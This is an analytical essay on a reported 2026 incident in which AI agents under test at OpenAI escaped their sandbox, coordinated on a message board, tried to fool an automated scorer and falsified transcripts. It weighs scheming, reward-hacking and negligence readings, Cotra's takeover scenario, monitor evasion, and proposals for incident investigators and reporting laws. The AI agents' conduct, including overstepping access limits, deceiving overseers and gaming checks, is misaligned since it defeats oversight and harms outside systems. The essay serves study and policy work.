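If the agents in July were scheming, the most urgent research is on detecting deception and hidden aims. Researchers could study whether a model's internal activity reveals intentions that its chain of thought leaves out, or test whether it misbehaves when it seems to be unobserved. Reading its chain of thought would not be enough, because a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives, as Pachocki accepts.

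Treating the incident as an error favours better training tasks and less reward hacking. Researchers would look for tasks that are impossible by accident, try to teach models when to give up, and study how persistence turns into rule-breaking. One clue from OpenAI is that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. An experiment could vary reasoning length and task difficulty separately to see which matters more.

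Under the negligence reading, the main subject of research is the company. It needs better-engineered test facilities and better ways to get warnings to someone with the authority to act. A team at OpenAI had seen the messages in late May, and better detection of deception would not have helped if only that team had received the findings. People who study accidents in aviation or nuclear power may know more about this than AI researchers do.

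The readings can also support opposite conclusions about the same technique. If a model cheats because training rewarded cheating, penalising every instance that a monitor catches is a reasonable correction, but if it has hidden aims, the same penalties might teach it to cheat only in ways the monitor misses. Mowshowitz raises this objection to OpenAI's plan. He also worries that relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring could put indirect pressure on models to disguise their reasoning. Training against every monitor would therefore be risky. Developers could keep some monitors out of training and use them to check whether the model had merely learned to hide its cheating from the others.

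Some work is worth doing under all three readings, such as keeping records that agents cannot alter. These records would make it harder for a scheming model to hide its actions and for a reward-hacking model to fool a scorer, and investigators could later use them to see which warnings a company had missed. Strong barriers with independent layers are useful for similar reasons. Regular practice at shutting models down is also useful, since the failure in September would have been just as serious if the model had been hostile.

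### Routine problem or deep one?

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has treated a deep problem as a routine one. He rejects the company's claim that the intrusion was an outlier, because impossible tasks will always slip into training, OpenAI made its models persistent on purpose, and security will sometimes fail. He concludes that alignment has to hold even when people make ordinary mistakes. He argues that removing opportunities to cheat one at a time leaves a model that still looks for them, and he compares OpenAI's aim of preventing "similar incidents" to improving fire safety only on the street where a house has burned down.

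He thinks the plan's alignment measures are better than he expected and close to the best that OpenAI could realistically do with its current approach. But he doubts that correcting individual behaviours will work for much longer as models improve, and he prefers Anthropic's effort to give its models a good character.

The September escape supports his main point. Another model got online without permission, during a different task and through a different gap, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its barriers. There is less evidence for his preference for Anthropic's approach, since Claude models also broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI also accepts that future incidents may look different and says its priority is to develop general techniques, so he and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether its present methods can produce them.

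Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was alarmed by how badly she had misjudged the incident before she saw the evidence. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of notes between them might be garbled, and that they were looking for answers to their tasks. She was surprised by how many agents were involved, how much they communicated, their interest in the scorer, their willingness to help one another at their own expense, and their efforts to falsify transcripts. Since a specialist had been wrong about so much, early public interpretations deserved even less confidence.

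Cotra describes the intrusion as more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She bases this judgement on how much more ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were than those in earlier public cases. She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation within a company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. Newer models could then join the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed them more of its work.

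She worries that later agents could use the same skills on human investigators that these agents used on an automated scorer. This argument does not depend on interpreting the agents' behaviour as scheming. She also fears that the next serious incident may be harder to see, either because agents conceal it better or because a company plays it down. Her evidence for a trend is the weakest part of the argument, because she compares typical earlier cheating with one extreme case in which OpenAI had reduced its safeguards.

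### Staff, money and publications

OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but does not say how many. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

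OpenAI was losing experienced safety staff at the same time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left, as had two other people who had led safety or alignment work. They may have left for reasons unrelated to the intrusion, but their departures mean that redirecting staff did not necessarily strengthen OpenAI's safety effort.

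OpenAI's publications have changed more visibly. By late September it was releasing reports on individual cases of misalignment, including some that did little harm. In one case, a model publicly exposed a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Regular reports like these give outside researchers more to study than one famous intrusion does.

These changes at one company cannot show whether alignment research as a whole moved towards deception, training or test facilities. Comparing grants, job advertisements and papers from before and after July would show this better. Papers would be the slowest to reflect a change, because most of those published in the autumn of 2026 reported work started before the intrusion.

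## Can a mistaken first interpretation be prevented or corrected?

Mistaken first interpretations are hard to prevent, because companies, journalists and politicians have to comment before anyone has studied the evidence. Hugging Face first blamed the July 2026 intrusion on an unknown attacker, and Anthropic did not withdraw its first judgement of its own incidents until September. Correcting a mistake is more realistic, but it requires an investigator who can access the evidence, has no stake in the findings and is free to publish them. In aviation, governments give that job to permanent accident investigators.

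### How an accident investigator works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil plane crashes and serious accidents in other transport. It can subpoena evidence, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records, as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI explain in an article quoted by Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*. The board has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, the department's aviation regulator.

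The NTSB usually lets the manufacturer and the airline join an investigation because they know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers, and the board reaches its conclusions without them. Victims can't use those conclusions as evidence when they sue for damages. Separating the inquiry from blame should make engineers and pilots more willing to talk, although prosecutors can still bring their own cases.

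The board also publishes in stages. A preliminary report, usually after about a month, sets out facts without naming a cause. The final report, which gives the probable cause, often takes a year or more. If investigators find an urgent danger before then, they can recommend action at once. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the NTSB called for a ban on helicopters flying the army helicopter's route when planes were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed within days.

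However, the NTSB can only recommend changes, so finding the right cause does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Six months after it issued its final recommendations on the Washington collision, few changes had followed, according to The Washington Post's *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (2026). Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board's chair was also asking Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures.

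Since 2000, American law has required the NTSB to let the FBI lead a crash investigation if the attorney general decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime. The law assumes that only a human can act deliberately. A similar law for AI would have to say who leads when a model may have acted deliberately. Otherwise, officials might have to choose between the scheming and error interpretations before the investigation starts.

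### What METR and Redwood were allowed to do

METR published a proposal for investigating AI incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy people's intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

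According to The Decoder's summary, a full inquiry would first establish how far the misbehaviour went, including whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address it. They could also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

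| | NTSB | METR's proposal | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to investigate? | The board | Independent researchers lead or review the inquiry | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions |
| Evidence | Subpoenas, and a duty on companies to preserve records | All models involved, full transcripts, staff interviews, searches of training data | About 1,300 transcripts and answers from staff, but no use of the main model |
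| Time | Often a year or more | Weeks or months, with narrower findings sooner | Six days on site |
| Control over the report | The board | Independent researchers share their findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The six days were an improvement on the two-day visit OpenAI had first planned. Greenblatt and colleagues sent OpenAI reports pointing out gaps in the data, and the company invited them back twice. OpenAI also commented on their draft, and they changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent.

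Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, was much more critical, saying that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Fortune, 2026). He compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Representative Casar's office objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the records.

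Wildeford is right about the scope and the time, but the comparison with destroyed wreckage goes too far because most of the logs survived. OpenAI also says it encrypted the main model and locked it away, so a future investigator with legal powers might still be able to run it. The main problem is that OpenAI decided which days would be examined and what the public could read. Depending on the company for expertise matters less, since the NTSB does that too.

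The outside investigators still corrected a great deal, but they learned of the falsified records only on their third visit. That delay is a good reason to copy the NTSB's practice of publishing early facts without naming a cause.

Investigators cannot control how other people retell their findings. Common Dreams wrote that the agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, but the passage it quoted from Arnold and Llerena correctly says that the agents were worried about an automated scoring system.

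### Does AI need its own investigator?

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify about serious AI incidents. They point out that the only outsiders to examine the July intrusion did so with OpenAI's consent. To reassure companies, they would allow investigations only after clear triggers, protect some confidential information and give one agency priority to prevent overlapping inquiries. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups also asked the administration for an independent investigation.

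DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that in November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. The United States set up a similar body in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major computer intrusions. It was modelled partly on the NTSB but had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A new board would need the legal power to compel evidence and members whom a president could not easily remove.

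It would also need much better technical resources than a few people with laptops have. Greenblatt and colleagues relied on OpenAI for computing credits and for the models that did most of the reading, which is a weak position for an investigator when those models are under suspicion.

Investigators also depend on records that an agent has not altered. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI systems' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems. That month it also reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI gave them more time for this than for the July inquiry, but again did so voluntarily.

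### What companies have to report

An investigator can only start work if it hears about an incident. Most reporting rules for AI depend on harm that has already happened.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers a report? | Death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Much the same as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
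| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Do incidents inside a laboratory count? | They can, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it | Much the same as in California | Mostly not, if the model has not yet reached the market |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares California's law with the EU's and finds that only California's clause on deception does not require confirmed harm. The clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that it applied to the July intrusion, because agents falsified transcripts in a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool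 a scorer and that this did not make catastrophe more likely.

A duty to report would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public within two days of stopping the test. It would have mattered more for the earlier signs. OpenAI admitted in September that it had not disclosed the edits its agents made to a German wiki in May and June, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those edits hurt nobody, so a rule based on harm would probably not have covered them either.

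Gomez and colleagues wrote criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, then applied them to ten cases. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, would count immediately, even if no one had been hurt. Five cases led to a full response, two to a lower-level alert, and three to neither. The case of an autonomous agent pursuing misaligned aims led only to an alert. Because the researchers both wrote the criteria and chose the cases, the exercise is better at finding gaps in the criteria than at showing that they work.

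One gap in the California and EU laws is that they largely assess incidents one at a time. European financial rules, by contrast, require banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to combine the message board in May and the takeover of the package service in June into a single, more alarming case. The staff who handled each event might then have found it harder to treat the next as new.

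*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a broader trigger. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write down its argument that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could examine the model to find the cause, and could order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, which is much more than the NTSB can do.

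Ortega borrowed these ideas from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. His proposal covers only models already available to the public, so it would have missed most of the agents in July. But he notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of argument for internal use. OpenAI would have had something to report by late May if it had claimed in writing that agents under test could not reach the internet.

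A strict duty can also discourage people from speaking up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries. It found that systems rarely succeed at both promoting learning and punishing wrongdoing, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. Wei and Heim propose running separate systems. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

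An AI regulator could combine compulsory reports of serious incidents with a confidential channel for near misses. OpenAI staff who saw the messages in May could have used such a channel even if their managers thought the matter trivial.

### Should anyone rely on warning shots?

Some people who worry about AI expect a limited disaster to convince others of the danger. They argue that governments act on problems that voters and officials have felt. The United States tightened its drug laws after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and those laws have lasted even though they also delay useful medicines. By contrast, when an AI company's agents hacked another AI company, most people saw it as somebody else's problem. If the agents had shut down a hospital or an airport, demand for new rules would probably have been much stronger.

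In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls hoping for a disaster callous, because preventing disasters is the purpose of her work. She also thinks a disaster would not have the hoped-for effect. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next.

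She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another would blame a faulty software update, and some relatives would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. She writes that the default result is "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy".

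A comment under the essay quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see an incident as a warning shot while another sees it as a minor bug, and people may even take each near miss as proof that the danger is exaggerated.

The July intrusion partly supports Elmore. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of it, and the people who used it most effectively, such as Ted Lieu, had a proposal ready. But it led members of both parties to question OpenAI, and few of them were already campaigning about loss of control. Even a confusing event can therefore reach people who were not prepared for it.

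People who have already decided what an AI disaster will look like may recognise a real one sooner. They may also see one in an ambiguous event, a drawback of preparation that Elmore does not discuss. Her preference for an immediate reaction "in the gut" makes this mistake more likely. So does advice to publicise whichever incidents make a favoured policy look urgent, because it selects incidents for their usefulness rather than for what they show. Campaigners could reduce the risk by saying beforehand what evidence would count against their interpretation.

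Waiting for a better warning could also be a mistake. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the intrusion was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Others doubt that governments need a disaster before they act, because politicians who understood that AI could kill them too would have a personal reason to act.

### When shocks led to international agreements

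Famous disasters have led to international agreements in some cases and not in others:

- **Three Mile Island (1979)** produced no treaty. The harm stayed inside the United States, which could correct its own rules.
- **Chernobyl (1986)** led to two treaties within five months, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping them. Radioactive fallout had crossed many borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft a text.
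- **The ozone hole (1985)** led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974. By the time scientists discovered the hole, a United Nations body had prepared the ground for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had alternatives to sell.
- **Pandemics** have a mixed record. SARS led to stronger international health rules in 2005, but the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no new treaty. After COVID-19, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement.

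These cases suggest that agreement is more likely when harm crosses borders, the cause is clear, an institution is ready to act and governments' interests align. A clear cause matters most for framing. Scientists could trace the 1986 fallout to a Soviet reactor, but governments still argue about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and that dispute has made cooperation harder. Cooperation could also be harder after an AI incident that one country called scheming and another called carelessness.

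The comparison cannot show how much each condition contributes. People cite these cases because they are famous and well documented, so they are not a representative sample. The list of conditions also comes from the same cases that seem to confirm it. Fukushima is a useful check because the 2011 accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency was available, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

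### Acting before the findings arrive

Governments cannot always wait for an investigator. After the crash of TWA Flight 800 they would have waited four years. Whether to act sooner depends on how likely the first interpretation is to be right and on what the remedy costs. A government should act early if:

chance that the interpretation is right × chance of another incident before the findings × damage the remedy would prevent > cost of the remedy until then

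Suppose an inquiry will take six months, with a 20% chance that another intrusion in that time would do $500 million of damage. Officials think there is a 30% chance that scheming by the AI caused the first intrusion. A remedy that works only against scheming would be worth 0.3 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $30 million. A remedy that works whatever the cause would be worth 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million. If each costs $50 million for the six months, the government should adopt the second now and wait for the inquiry before deciding on the first.

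The numbers are invented, and the answer changes if the possible damage is much larger. If it were $5 billion, even the remedy for scheming would be worth $300 million. This is why people who fear human extinction want to act on a small chance that a model schemed, while people who expect only more intrusions would rather wait. Better evidence about what happened in July would not fully settle their disagreement, because they also differ about how bad the next incident could be.

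The safest laws to pass first are therefore those that make sense under every interpretation of the incident. Congress could require companies to preserve records after an incident, give an investigator the right to see them, and extend reporting requirements to tests and unreleased models. These measures would also make interpretations of the next incident more accurate. But they mostly collect information, so if the AI was in fact scheming and the next incident is far worse, better records would come too late to help the victims.

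For riskier measures, lawmakers can set a date on which the law expires or must be reviewed. The FRONTIER Act does this on a small scale with its emergency orders, which lapse unless the government renews them. But the record of expiry dates is not very encouraging. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. By then, agencies had grown used to the powers, and politicians did not want to be blamed for another attack.

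A review is more likely to correct a mistake if it is triggered by new evidence rather than scheduled for a fixed date. Congress could pass a temporary limit on certain tests and require a new vote within, say, 90 days of the investigator's final report. Members would then have to compare the law with the cause the investigator had found. The law would also need a final expiry date, so that nobody could keep it in force by delaying the report.
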